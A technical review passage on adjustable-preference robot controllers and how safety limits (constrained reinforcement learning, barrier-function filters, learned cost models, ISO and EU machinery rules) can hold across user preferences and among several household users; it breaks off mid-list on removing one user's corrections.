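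### Changing the preference in mid-motion

A new preference can reach the policy almost at once, but the robot's legs are still positioned for the old one. A trotting four-legged robot moves diagonally opposite legs together, whereas a bounding one moves its front legs together and then its back legs. If the input switches gaits halfway through a stride, the new gait must start from an unusual posture. A policy trained with a fixed preference in each rollout may have encountered both the posture and the new preference, but rarely together.

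*Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025) reports problems that occurred when an operator switched a robot's gait by hand. With a baseline controller, the robot failed when it went from bounding to galloping, and sometimes its power protection shut it down. When it switched from trotting to bounding at the wrong point in its stride, its rear knees nearly touched the ground or its front legs rose very high. A preference input that changes the gait could plausibly cause the same problems, although the operator here was choosing between skills, not adjusting a preference.

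The few tests of preference switching have gone well, though most were easy. In Leng and colleagues' simulated test, the robot either followed a steady command of 1 metre per second or yielded to a steady force of 20 N, but never had to do both at once. Nothing pushed it suddenly while the weights changed. *PCHC* shows one simulated switch from one extreme to the other and reports no instability, but gives no measurements or number of attempts. For the pirouette on a real robot, Alegre and colleagues had tuned the changes in advance.

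The strongest evidence comes from Namura and colleagues, whose real robot coped with frequent changes of weights. But a penalty in training discouraged the network that chose the weights from changing them suddenly:

penalty = c · ‖new weights − old weights‖²

Going from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in one jump gives a penalty of 2c, while ten equal steps give a total of 0.2c, so the network learns to make gradual changes. The factor c is larger when the robot is steady and smaller when its command or posture changes quickly, which lets the network react faster during those changes. Namura and colleagues did not test the robot without this penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty helps.

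A person moving a slider has no such training, but software could limit how fast the weights change. At a maximum of 0.5 per second, moving a weight from one extreme to the other would take two seconds, or 100 steps at 50 steps a second. The robot could adjust its posture during that time, which would probably make a fall less likely.

A rate limit would also delay a request for caution. A robot walking at 1 metre per second would cover up to two metres before the change was complete. If the robot has two stable gaits with an unstable one in between, a slower change would also keep it in the unstable gait for longer. Waiting for a suitable point in the stride before switching might work better then. None of these studies tests either option on a preference that a person changes by hand.

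Another approach is to vary the force limit during training. Lu and colleagues change it every five seconds, so their policy learns to handle new limits while something is pushing or pulling on the robot. This should make it safer to change the limit during contact, although they don't report a test in which someone does so during a hug.

### Asking for caution

An adjustable preference can also make a robot safer, because a user can ask for caution without retraining the robot. In *PCHC*, going from full energy saving to full robustness raises the share of robots that stay up under strong pushes from 62.2% to 96.6%, compared with 69.2% for HoST. A user could likewise lower the force limit on Lu and colleagues' robot before it picks up something fragile. Nguyen and colleagues add that such inputs are easy to inspect and reverse, an advantage over changing the policy's parameters.

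This is a good argument against building one fixed compromise into every robot, but a weaker one against a fixed policy that is always cautious. The fixed policies in *PCHC* performed about as well as the adjustable one at the same weights. An engineer who cared only about preventing falls could therefore train for full robustness and leave out the preference setting, which would make the robot cautious even when nobody asked it to be.

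A person also has to notice the danger in time to request caution. The policy may respond almost at once, but a person needs much longer to see a problem and find the right control. The caution setting is therefore most useful for risks people can foresee, such as a toddler coming to visit, and won't help much if someone bumps into the robot without warning.

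## How can safety limits hold whatever the preference?

Suppose the tea robot can take two routes. The fast one earns 10 for speed and has a 2% chance of ending in a collision. The slow one earns 6 and never ends in a collision. If a collision costs 100, the fast route has an average safety cost of 2. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the routes score:

fast route = 10w − 2(1 − w) = 12w − 2

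slow route = 6w

The fast route wins once w exceeds 1/3, so equal weights lead to one collision in every 50 trips on average.

A larger collision penalty only raises the value of w at which the robot switches to the fast route. With a penalty of 1,000 per collision, the robot switches once w exceeds 5/6, and at w = 1 the penalty has no effect. An engineer could cap w at 0.9 and set the penalty above 1,800, so that the robot would take the slow route at every permitted setting. But that penalty is only enough for these two routes. If an obstacle reduced the value of the slow route from 6 to 2, the penalty would have to double.

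Users can't change PROMO's fixed gait terms, but those terms are still added to the others, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. In *PCHC*, users set the weight on robustness, so they could trade it away completely. A hard constraint must hold regardless of the user's weights or gains elsewhere.

### Limits on averages and limits on actions

An engineer could require that at most 1% of trips end in a collision. This rules out always taking the fast route, whatever the user's weights. However, a robot that chooses its route by coin toss before each trip still meets the limit. Half its trips have a 2% risk and half have none, so the average is 1%, and it earns 8 for speed. Anyone standing in the hallway during a fast trip faces a 2% risk.

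A limit on each trip prevents this. If no trip may have a risk above 1%, the robot can never take the fast route. A limit can also apply to every action, for example "never move faster than 0.2 metres per second within half a metre of a person". The robot can check a rule like this at each step, but it can only estimate a collision rate over many trips.

A preference-conditioned policy can also meet a safety limit on average across users while exceeding it for some of them. For example, suppose the limit allows collisions on 1% of trips. Half the users are hurried and always get a fast route, where 2% of trips end in a collision. The other half are cautious and always get a slow route, where none do. The collision rate across all trips is 1%, which meets the limit, but the hurried users face twice the allowed risk. The limit therefore has to hold separately for every preference w.

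### Constrained reinforcement learning

*Constrained reinforcement learning* builds a limit on averages into training. Besides rewards, each step has a *cost*, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. J_R(π) is the policy's expected return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The usual method gives the cost a price, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and changes that price during training. The policy learns to maximize

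J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

and after each round the software updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Here η sets the size of the change.

In the two-route example, replacing a slow trip with a fast one gains 4 for speed and adds 0.02 collisions, so the fast route is worth taking until λ reaches 4 / 0.02 = 200. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 1,000. A policy that always takes the fast route is 0.01 over the limit, so λ rises by 10 per round and reaches 200 after 20 rounds. Above 200, the policy takes only the slow route and λ falls. λ may then swing back and forth around 200, or the policy may settle on a mixture of the two routes.

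The right penalty multiplier depends on the user's preference. Suppose the user now weighs speed against energy use, with weight w on speed, and both routes use the same energy. A fast trip then gains 4w, so the multiplier has to reach 200w. A multiplier of 100 is just enough at w = 0.5. At w = 0.9, the same multiplier gives a fast trip a penalty of only 2 against a gain of 3.6, so the robot would always take it. A preference-conditioned policy therefore needs a multiplier that varies with w, and engineers need to check the limit at many settings, especially the extreme ones.

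In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), simulated robots run as fast as possible under a speed limit. Each step above the limit adds 1 to the rollout's cost, which may average at most 5 across rollouts. A policy that exactly meets this constraint still breaks the speed limit for five steps in an average rollout, which may surprise someone expecting a hard limit. A standard algorithm with access to the true costs ended slightly above the permitted average on three of six tasks.

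The penalty for exceeding the safety limit rises only after the policy has exceeded it. This is harmless in simulation, but a robot that keeps learning in someone's home would have to break the limit there to learn it.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each action after the policy has chosen it. The best-known kind uses a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive when the robot's state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For example, h could be the tea robot's distance from the nearest person minus 0.5 metres.

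The filter allows h to shrink, but more slowly as it gets closer to zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Suppose the robot is heading straight for a person standing still, and α is 2 per second. Then h shrinks at the robot's speed, so the robot may move at no more than 2 × (distance − 0.5) metres per second. That is 2 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, 1 at 1 metre, 0.4 at 0.7 metres and zero at 0.5 metres. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second, the filter leaves it unchanged at a distance of 1 metre but cuts it to 0.4 metres per second at 0.7 metres.

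For a robot with many joints, the filter needs a model of how its actions u change its state. A common form is

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is what happens without any action and g is the effect of the action. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy wanted:

choose u to minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α · h(x)

The preference w enters this calculation only through u_policy. A user can make the policy command a higher speed, but no setting of w changes which speeds the filter permits.

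If the robot starts within the limit and can meet the condition at every moment, h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), which is always positive. This mathematical guarantee applies to any policy network. However, it is proved for the model, so it holds on a real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

One of the filter's assumptions is that the robot knows where people are. If its sensor overestimates the distance to a person by 20 cm, the robot will stop 30 cm away instead of 50. If the sensor misses someone entirely, the filter does nothing. Engineers can add a margin for measurement errors, but not for a person the robot never detects.

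The filter also assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires. At 1 metre per second with α = 2, the rule calls for braking at 2 metres per second squared. A robot that can manage only a quarter of that needs 1 metre to stop. The filter doesn't start slowing it until it is 1 metre from the person, so it would stop only on reaching them. A better h takes the braking distance into account:

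h = distance − 0.5 − speed² / (2 × maximum braking)

At 1 metre per second and with maximum braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot must start braking 1.5 metres away. The model is harder to get right for a humanoid, because stopping abruptly mid-stride may make it fall.

A moving person can make the condition impossible to meet. If someone 60 cm away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 0.8 metres per second, which it cannot do with a wall behind it. A designer can then promise only that the robot will avoid making things worse, for instance by stopping and going limp.

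The user's preference affects how much safety depends on these assumptions. A cautious policy slows the robot well before the filter would, so a 20 cm sensor error may have no effect, but a fast policy relies on the filter every time the robot passes someone. Engineers should therefore test the filter with the fastest preference the robot accepts, even though the filter's formula is the same for every user.

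### Learning a limit from comparisons

A filter needs each limit written as a formula, and many limits are hard to write that way. People can often recognize an unsafe pass but can't say which distance, speed and angle made it unsafe. Li and colleagues therefore learn the cost from people's judgements. They train on comparisons between pairs of rollouts and on a label marking each rollout as safe or unsafe.

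A cost model gives each rollout a score Ĉ, where zero is the limit. It learns from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the rollout with the lower cost is more likely to win. For the labels, it uses

P(rollout is safe) = sigmoid(−Ĉ)

A model can rank and label every rollout correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the permitted average cost is 5. Nine rollouts each cost 2, and in the tenth the robot hits an obstacle, gets stuck against it and incurs a cost of 50. The average is 6.8, which is over the limit. Relative to the limit, the true scores are −3 for each of the nine and +45 for the tenth. A model that gives the tenth only +3 still ranks it last and labels it unsafe, but it puts the average at −2.4, well within the limit. Collisions often lead to further trouble, so a few rollouts commonly have very large costs, which the standard model tends to underestimate.

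The remedy in the paper is a *dead zone*. The model has to score unsafe rollouts above a positive number δ, not just above zero:

loss for an unsafe rollout = −log sigmoid(Ĉ − δ)

For a rollout with Ĉ = 1, training normally pushes the score up with a strength of 0.27, and setting δ = 1 raises that to 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that unsafe rollouts end up with higher scores than they would without the dead zone. They don't prove that the scores reach the right level, because that depends on δ. In their tests, δ = 0.1 was too small, and δ = 2 made the robot too cautious. While the policy trains, people label a few of its new rollouts, and the software adjusts δ until the model's predicted share of unsafe rollouts matches the share in the labels.

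The table shows average true costs over five training runs.

| Task (permitted average) | True costs known | With dead zone | Standard Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (5) | 4.82 | 4.66 | 5.58 |
| Two-legged walker (5) | 4.88 | 4.62 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.03 | 4.85 | 5.89 |
| Reaching a goal (20) | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 |
| Pushing a box (35) | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 |
| Pressing a button (40) | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 |

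With the dead zone, the average was within the limit on all six tasks, while the standard model exceeded it on five. The safer behaviour reduced reward on some tasks. When pushing a box, the robot earned a third less than the algorithm that knew the true costs. Results also varied between training runs, with a spread of 5.65 on the button task, so some of those policies probably went over 40.

When the cost model was trained only on data collected beforehand, without labels on the policy's own rollouts, the average cost rose to 22.70 for reaching a goal and 37.48 for pushing a box, both over the limit. Keeping the cost model accurate is harder with a preference-conditioned policy, because each weighting produces its own kind of rollout. A cost model trained mostly on cautious rollouts may be wrong about hurried ones. The method also assumes that the feedback contains no mistakes.

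### Training on preferences and safety labels together

A cost model's errors carry over into any policy that trains on it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) introduces PreSA, a method that trains the policy directly on human feedback about short rollout segments, without a cost model. People say which of two segments does the task better, and separately whether each segment is safe.

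The method starts from a reference policy that imitates all the recorded segments. It then scores each segment by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to take the segment's actions:

score = β · Σ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Safe segments should score above the average and unsafe ones below it. PreSA turns the difference into a probability:

P(correct label) = sigmoid(±(score − average score))

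The sign is plus for a safe segment and minus for an unsafe one. A safe segment that scores 2 above the average gets a probability of 0.88. Training fits the policy to people's preferences while requiring this probability to average at least δ across the data, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the preference fit against the safety requirement.

So the constraint applies only on average, to how the policy rates old recordings, and doesn't directly limit what the robot does. In one simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the permitted level, but at 0.85 the cost was still 1.13 times that level. An engineer would have to find a suitable δ by testing, because the method doesn't translate a cost limit into a value of δ.

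Gong and colleagues tested PreSA on 38 simulated tasks, with labels generated from the true costs. In their detailed results, the average cost was within the limit on 31 tasks. Across the 21 SafetyGym tasks, the cost averaged 1.23 times the limit. The main text lists ten of these tasks and gives an average of 0.78, although the ten figures average 0.89. Each task's score is itself an average over three limits of different strictness. The drone task counts as safe because its average score is 0.72, but its cost was 1.34 times the strictest limit.

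In two driving tasks, people supplied the feedback and judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PreSA's runs as safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences and 63% for a method that learns separate reward and cost models. Asking about safety separately seems to help, since the policy trained on overall preferences had no separate safety labels, but about one in seven of PreSA's runs was still unsafe.

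Wrong safety labels can push the cost over the limit. When Gong and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels on four tasks, the cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 times the limit on one task and from 0.72 to 1.41 times on another, but stayed within the limit on the other two.

### What a crowd agrees on

Developers may already have thousands of comparisons from people who were never asked about safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract the limits those people share. They assume that each person's reward has two parts:

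reward = personal part + shared part

The shared part of the reward is −K for an unsafe action and zero for anything else. If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe rollout to any unsafe one. For example, if a rollout has 400 steps and the personal part is between −1 and 1 at each step, the personal totals of any two rollouts differ by at most 800, so any K above 800 is large enough. Lin and Brown prove that, with such a K and unlimited data, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will rank every safe rollout above every unsafe one.

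A developer might want to add this reward model to the reward for a new task:

new reward = (1 − ω) · task reward + ω · crowd reward

A small ω lets the task outweigh safety, which is the same problem the two routes have. The crowd reward also contains people's personal goals, so if ω is large and one group supplies most of the data, the robot pursues that group's goal instead of the new task.

Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. They use variational preference learning to infer a code for each kind of user and train a policy that behaves as that user would like. They then freeze this policy and train a second one that picks a code at each step to do the new task. Since every user avoided the unsafe actions, a policy that switches between their behaviours should avoid those actions too.

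They tested this in six simulated environments with simulated users. The table shows average task reward relative to a method that knew the true safety rule, and average violations relative to a policy trained on the task alone.

| | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task and crowd rewards, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combining behaviours (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
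| Task reward plus a model of safety comparisons only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Combining behaviours removed at least 97% of the violations on average, though one version left 17% of them when reaching for a target. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the average results from combining behaviours changed by less than 0.02, while the weighted sum lost at least 0.1. The best result, shown in the last row, came from having the simulated users compare rollouts for safety alone. A developer who can still ask people questions should therefore ask about safety separately. Recovering safety preferences from general ones makes sense mainly when the data already exists.

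### When everyone misses the same hazard

A large group can cancel out mistakes its members make independently, but not a mistake they all share. If each of five people independently has a 20% chance of overlooking a hazard, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03%. But if they are all watching the same video and the camera angle hides an oxygen tube trailing across the floor, all five will miss it, and adding more viewers won't help.

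None of the three learning methods can recover from a hazard that nobody noticed. In Lin and Brown's model, the shared part of the reward is zero for such a hazard, so the comparisons contain no information about it. With the dead zone, the software adjusts δ to match the share of rollouts that people labelled unsafe, so an overlooked hazard makes the model look well calibrated when it isn't. PreSA would treat a segment in which the robot runs over the tube as a safe example.

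The papers' tests with wrong feedback don't cover this case. Gong and colleagues flip labels at random, as do Lin and Brown, who find that violations rise with noise while task reward hardly changes. A developer who watched only the task reward would therefore not notice that safety was getting worse. A better test would label every instance of one hazard as safe and check whether the policy still avoids it. The policy almost certainly wouldn't, unless the hazard resembled one that people had noticed.

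If the people comparing videos all miss the same danger, more comparisons of those videos won't reveal it. Other information might, such as force measurements, accident reports, or an engineer's list of everything that could go wrong in a room. An occupational therapist may also spot dangers that most viewers would miss.

### RAG-Diff: limits that differ from person to person

Some limits are specific to one person, so they can't come from a crowd. A person receiving care may want the robot to avoid a patch of sore skin, or to press less hard than it would on someone else. *RAG-Diff* (Ye, Ha and colleagues, 2026) stores such limits in a memory and uses them to steer a frozen diffusion policy. Its main example is a robot arm that washes a person lying in bed.

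Each memory entry holds an encoded description of what the cameras saw, a short stretch of movement from a demonstration, and the limits that applied, such as a maximum force or an area to avoid. At run time, the robot repeats five steps.

1. Encode the scene. A frozen vision-language model turns the latest camera images into a list of numbers.

2. Retrieve the closest match. The software finds the entries whose numbers are most similar and reads out their movements and limits.

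3. Steer by example. At each step of removing noise, the policy makes one prediction with the retrieved movement as an extra input and one without it. The software exaggerates the difference, much as π0.7 does with its labels.

4. Steer by the limits. The software works out what the finished movement would look like, calculates how far it would break the limits, and changes it to reduce the violation.

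5. Carry out the movement and start again.

For force, the violation in the fourth step is

J = Σ max(0, predicted force − limit)²

where a small network predicts the force at each point of the movement. For an area to avoid, it is

J = Σ max(0, margin − distance from the area)²

The software computes a weighted sum of these and reduces it by gradient descent, as Jia and How do with their delivery robot's paths.

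When a user asks for a lighter touch, the software looks for a similar scene in the memory. If it finds one, it replaces the limit stored there, and otherwise it adds a new entry. The policy doesn't change, so the new limit can take effect during the same wash.

The table shows the results for simulated bed bathing, where the force limit was 10 newtons and success meant removing more than 75% of the paint from the arm. Lower violation scores are better. The paper's table gives no unit for these scores, so a score of 0.17 doesn't necessarily mean that violations occurred 17% of the time.

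| | Success | Force violations | Area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Choosing among several movements | 50% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Steering with a trained classifier | 54% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Retrieved movement only | 70% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Limits only | 66% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| RAG-Diff (both) | 74% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The retrieved movement makes the robot better at washing but hardly affects violations, which fall mostly because of steering by the limits. Together, retrieval and steering cut force violations by about half and area violations by about two thirds. On a second simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, RAG-Diff reduced force violations from 0.25 to 0.09 and area violations from 0.42 to 0.17, although the trained classifier had slightly fewer area violations (0.14).

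Ye and colleagues also tested the robot on a manikin, running each method ten times per task. RAG-Diff washed the arm successfully in seven runs, compared with five for the policy alone. On the other three tasks (handing over medicine, serving a dish and cleaning a shelf), it succeeded in seven or eight runs, compared with four to six. The violation scores for the manikin are identical to the simulated ones for all six methods, including their spreads. Separate measurements would almost never match exactly, so this looks like a copying error, and the scores are no evidence of how often the real robot broke its limits.

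### What the people being washed thought

Eleven people then let the robot wash paint off their arms. Nine were young adults who wore a band that restricted their movement, and two were aged 63 and 64. Beforehand, the robot pressed on each person's arm with increasing force until they said it was becoming uncomfortable, and that force became their personal limit. During the wash, they could tell the robot to press more gently or avoid an area.

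The comparison method, steering by a trained classifier, started with a 10-newton force limit and an instruction to avoid the armpit, and could not change either during the session.

| Rating out of 5 | RAG-Diff | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The contact was comfortable | 4.42 | 3.09 |
| It became more comfortable over time | 4.38 | 2.68 |
| The robot adapted to my preferences | 4.29 | 1.82 |

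All three differences were statistically significant. Participants preferred RAG-Diff in 82% of cases, and in every case where they had changed a preference during the wash. This is good evidence that people value a robot that responds to such requests. It is weaker evidence for retrieval itself, because any method that could lower its force limit would have had an advantage over one that couldn't. The study reports how participants felt but not how often the robot exceeded their limits.

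### Why guidance is not a guarantee

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that steering reduces violations but doesn't rule them out. They call their constraints soft guidance and say real deployments should add hard safety guardrails.

A simplified calculation shows why violations remain. Suppose the limit is 5 newtons and the policy would press with 8 without it. Suppose also that the pull towards the policy's usual movement grows in proportion to the distance below 8, and the push from the limit grows in proportion to the distance above 5. If the two are equally strong, the robot presses with 6.5 newtons. If the push is nine times as strong, it presses with 5.3. A stronger push brings the force closer to the limit but never all the way, because the push falls to zero at 5 newtons. Too strong a push can also disrupt the movement. Setting the limit slightly lower than necessary would help.

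The steering also relies on a network's force prediction and a limit retrieved from memory, and either may be wrong. Retrieval depends on how the scene looks, but two scenes can look alike when the person's needs differ. Ye and colleagues motivate their work with the example of someone whose muscles tighten with fatigue, and who can accept firmer contact in the morning than later in the day. If the person's arm looks the same at both times, the robot would retrieve the morning's limit in the evening unless the person spoke up.

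A filter after the policy could catch many of these errors, provided that its limit doesn't come from the same memory. One arrangement would be to combine a fixed limit, which no preference can change, with the personal one:

force limit = the smaller of the fixed limit and the personal limit

With a fixed limit of 10 newtons, a robot can apply the 5 newtons one person requests but will apply only 10 if another requests 15. A retrieval error could still cause discomfort, but it could not raise the limit. The guidance would remain useful, because the filter rarely has to correct a policy that already aims for 5 newtons. This arrangement assumes that less force is always safer, which isn't true when the robot is supporting someone's weight. A robot that also does that job would need a separate limit for it.

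### What standards and the law require

Published safety rules also separate fixed limits from adjustable behaviour. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and robots that physically assist people. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, remove them through design where possible, then add protective measures, and use warnings only for the remaining risks. It also requires that a robot's wrong decisions not create an unacceptable risk. Control functions that limit speed or force must meet a stated level of reliability. It would be difficult to show that a neural network meets that level at every preference setting, but a simple, separate limiter is much easier to assess.

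ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots, so it doesn't cover a robot in someone's home. It has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation, and new editions of both came out in February 2025. The second part now includes guidance from ISO/TS 15066, the source of the pressure limits that Lu and colleagues cite for their hugging humanoid. Companies that make both factory and home robots may well use those limits for both, but the limits were written for workers, not for children or frail people.

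ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is law. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including through changes the machine makes while learning. A speed slider is therefore acceptable if every position is safe. A slider that trades away the robot's ability to stay upright near people would be much harder to defend.

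The regulation also requires machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The machines must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure this data is kept for a year. An independent body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function.

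A policy with frozen parameters and a preference input probably doesn't count as self-evolving, while one that retrains on its user's favourite rollouts, as in *PrefPI*, probably does. RAG-Diff is harder to classify because its policy is frozen but its memory grows. Manufacturers have a practical reason to put the safety functions in a fixed filter, because the learning system then performs none of them and should not need the independent assessment required for self-evolving systems that do.

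The regulation's coverage of home robots is less clear. It exempts household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly fits that description. A humanoid that carries tea, lifts laundry and helps someone out of a chair may not, so its manufacturer would need legal advice before relying on the exemption.

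## Whose preference counts when several people use the robot?

Ana and Ben share a robot that carries things around their flat. Ana wants it to be fast, so she gives speed a weight of 0.9 and quiet 0.1. Ben works from home and wants the reverse. The robot can move at a fast, moderate or slow pace, which score (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) for speed and quiet. To Ana, these paces are worth 9, 6 and 1. To Ben, they are worth 1, 6 and 9.

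Averaging their weights gives 0.5 each, and the moderate pace wins with 6 points against 5 for either extreme. Averaging works here because the moderate pace is a good compromise. If it scored (4, 4), as in the tea example, the robot would pick an extreme, leaving one person with 9 points and the other with 1.

Averaging can also let a majority win outright. If Ana's brother moves in and shares her weights, the average weight on speed rises to 0.63 and the fast pace wins, because averaging the weights is the same as maximizing the average score. Other rules would protect Ben:

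| | Ana | Brother | Ben | Average | Lowest | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 1 | 2.1 |

All three rules assume that a point means as much to Ben as it does to Ana, which is hard to check.

The robot could instead follow whoever spoke last. Ben's request for quiet would last only until Ana told the robot to hurry. This rule disadvantages people who speak less, are out of the room or cannot speak. Putting both requests in one prompt also doesn't resolve the conflict, since the policy tested on LIBERO-PeRM did not clearly favour either of two contradictory preferences.

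With separate profiles, the robot loads the preference weights of the person it is serving. But if Ana orders tea while Ben is on a call, he still hears the noise of the robot moving at the fast speed she prefers. The robot also has to tell people apart, and a visitor has no profile.

A manufacturer could offer one fast policy and one quiet policy, and give each customer the closer match. Someone who cares equally about speed and quiet would get 5 from either policy, but 6 from a moderate pace. Someone who mainly wants the robot not to frighten the dog could lose much more.

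### A few policies for many users

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, which presents the method PREC, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a few representative policies are more practical than one per user. Manufacturers of medical exoskeletons in the US have to validate their software, analyse its risks and evaluate it clinically, which they could hardly do for a separate policy per patient. Most users also give too little feedback to train their own policy.

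1. Learn how the robot moves. A network trains on everyone's recordings, without their labels, by predicting how each action changes the state.

2. Start a small number of reward models, for example three. Each one predicts whether a user would label a short recording "good" or "bad".

3. Assign each user to the reward model that best explains their labels.

4. Retrain each reward model on its own users' labels. Other users' labels also count, but only 5% as much. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

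5. Train one policy for each reward model.

Choosing a user's group takes far less feedback than learning a whole reward model. If one group's model gives each of the user's labels a probability of 0.8 and another's gives 0.6, ten labels are about 18 times more likely under the first model, and 50 labels are about 1.8 million times more likely.

The 5% share keeps a small group's reward model from fitting a few labels too closely, but it disadvantages unusual users. If one of 30 users is alone in a group, that person's labels have a weight of 1 and everyone else's have a combined weight of 1.45, so that person's reward model would be influenced mostly by people with other preferences.

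Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots, each with 30 scripted users. Every user weighed three qualities, such as stability, energy use and an even gait, and called a recording good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Each user labelled 50 or 100 recordings. In some tests, noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

The comparison included one policy for everyone, a separate policy for each user, and three earlier methods. One of the earlier methods fits a single reward model to conflicting feedback, and the other two learn a code for each user, as variational preference learning does. Without noise, PREC with three or five policies had the highest average score, geometric mean and score for the worst-off 30% of users on all four robots. These results largely held with noise.

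The table shows PREC's scores, averaged over versions with two, three and five policies.

| | All users | Worst-off 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Ant | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.58 | 0.48 |

On the ant, even the average is below 0.5, the level at which these users call a movement good. Kim and colleagues don't report results by users' distance from the nearest representative. The closest substitute is the result for the worst-off 30%, but some of those users may be badly off only because they want something that is hard for the robot to do.

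The advantage also depends on the amount of feedback. On the hopper, separate policies had the best average once each user gave 500 labels. With few labels, a single policy for everyone was best or nearly best for the worst-off users, so grouping people does not always protect minorities. The experiments used programs as users and did not include a real robot.

PREC also doesn't resolve Ana and Ben's disagreement. It would put them in different groups, and they would still have one robot.

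### When a second person gives a command

In *COMMET*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) study what a robot should do when people interrupt its task. Their system distinguishes four conflicts: the object is missing, someone is in the way, an object is in the wrong state (such as a closed door), or a second person talks to the robot or gives it a command. In the last case, the robot can carry on, stop to talk, switch to the new person or task, or tell its user and wait.

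Before using the robot, the user looks at 20 scenarios, five for each kind of conflict. For each scenario, they pick a response and rate its urgency on three levels. When a conflict occurs, GPT-4o summarizes the user's preferences from their five answers about that kind of conflict and picks a response.

Li and colleagues give no figure for how often GPT-4o picks the response the user would have chosen. They built an interface where users can rate its choices, but report no ratings. A useful test would check whether GPT-4o beats both random guessing, which is right 25% of the time with four options, and always repeating the user's most common answer.

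Their accuracy figures cover only conflict detection. The system was right in 87% of cases overall (95% of normal situations and 77% of conflicts) and took 1.8 seconds on average. GPT-4o alone was right in 74% of cases and only half of the conflicts. The researchers seem to have tuned the detection thresholds on the same test data, so the system may do slightly worse in a new home.

COMMET also fixes authority in advance by counting only the user's answers. In one example, the robot needs a sink where someone is washing their hands. If the user is in a hurry, the paper considers it best to tell that person to leave. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for social skills in household robots, instead requires the robot to name the people affected when requests conflict and to propose a compromise, an order or a refusal. Carrying out one side's request regardless counts as a failure.

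Even if a household agrees on a rule, the robot may not follow it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on pictures of household dilemmas with several possible actions. By default, the models favoured safety and people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritize a value that conflicted with their default choice, they picked a suitable action 13% to 25% of the time, while guessing would give about 20%. Fine-tuning raised one model from 18% to 78%. Most of the models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

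### Removing one user's corrections

If a policy keeps learning from several people's corrections, their preferences end up in the same parameters. *Who Taught the Robot That?* tests whether an operator can later remove one person's influence, for example because that person moved out, withdrew consent or taught the robot something harmful.

The study uses two simulated tasks. In Delivery2D, a robot carries an object through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal zone. In Arm3, a three-joint arm lifts an object over a block and places it on a shelf. The scripted users disagree about the final position, the speed, and either which gap to use (Delivery2D) or whether the elbow points up or down (Arm3). User H wants the object just outside the goal zone, or off the shelf, so a robot that obeys H fails the task.

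Users take turns in sessions of ten attempts. After each session, the policy trains for 200 steps. Half of each training batch comes from the latest corrections, a quarter from earlier ones in a replay buffer, and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

The aim of removal is to get the policy that would exist if the person had never taken part. The researchers can compute this policy by rerunning the whole simulation without that user. A real operator would have to approximate it from a log:

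- *Retraining* starts from the original policy and trains on everyone else's corrections, mixed together.
- *Replay* repeats the remaining sessions in their original order.
- *Relabelled replay* also rebuilds each correction to fit the policy being replayed.
- *Gradient ascent* trains the current policy to fit the removed user's corrections less well.
- *Adapters* give each user a small addition to the network, which the operator can delete.
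- *Continued training* keeps the current policy and carries on without the user.

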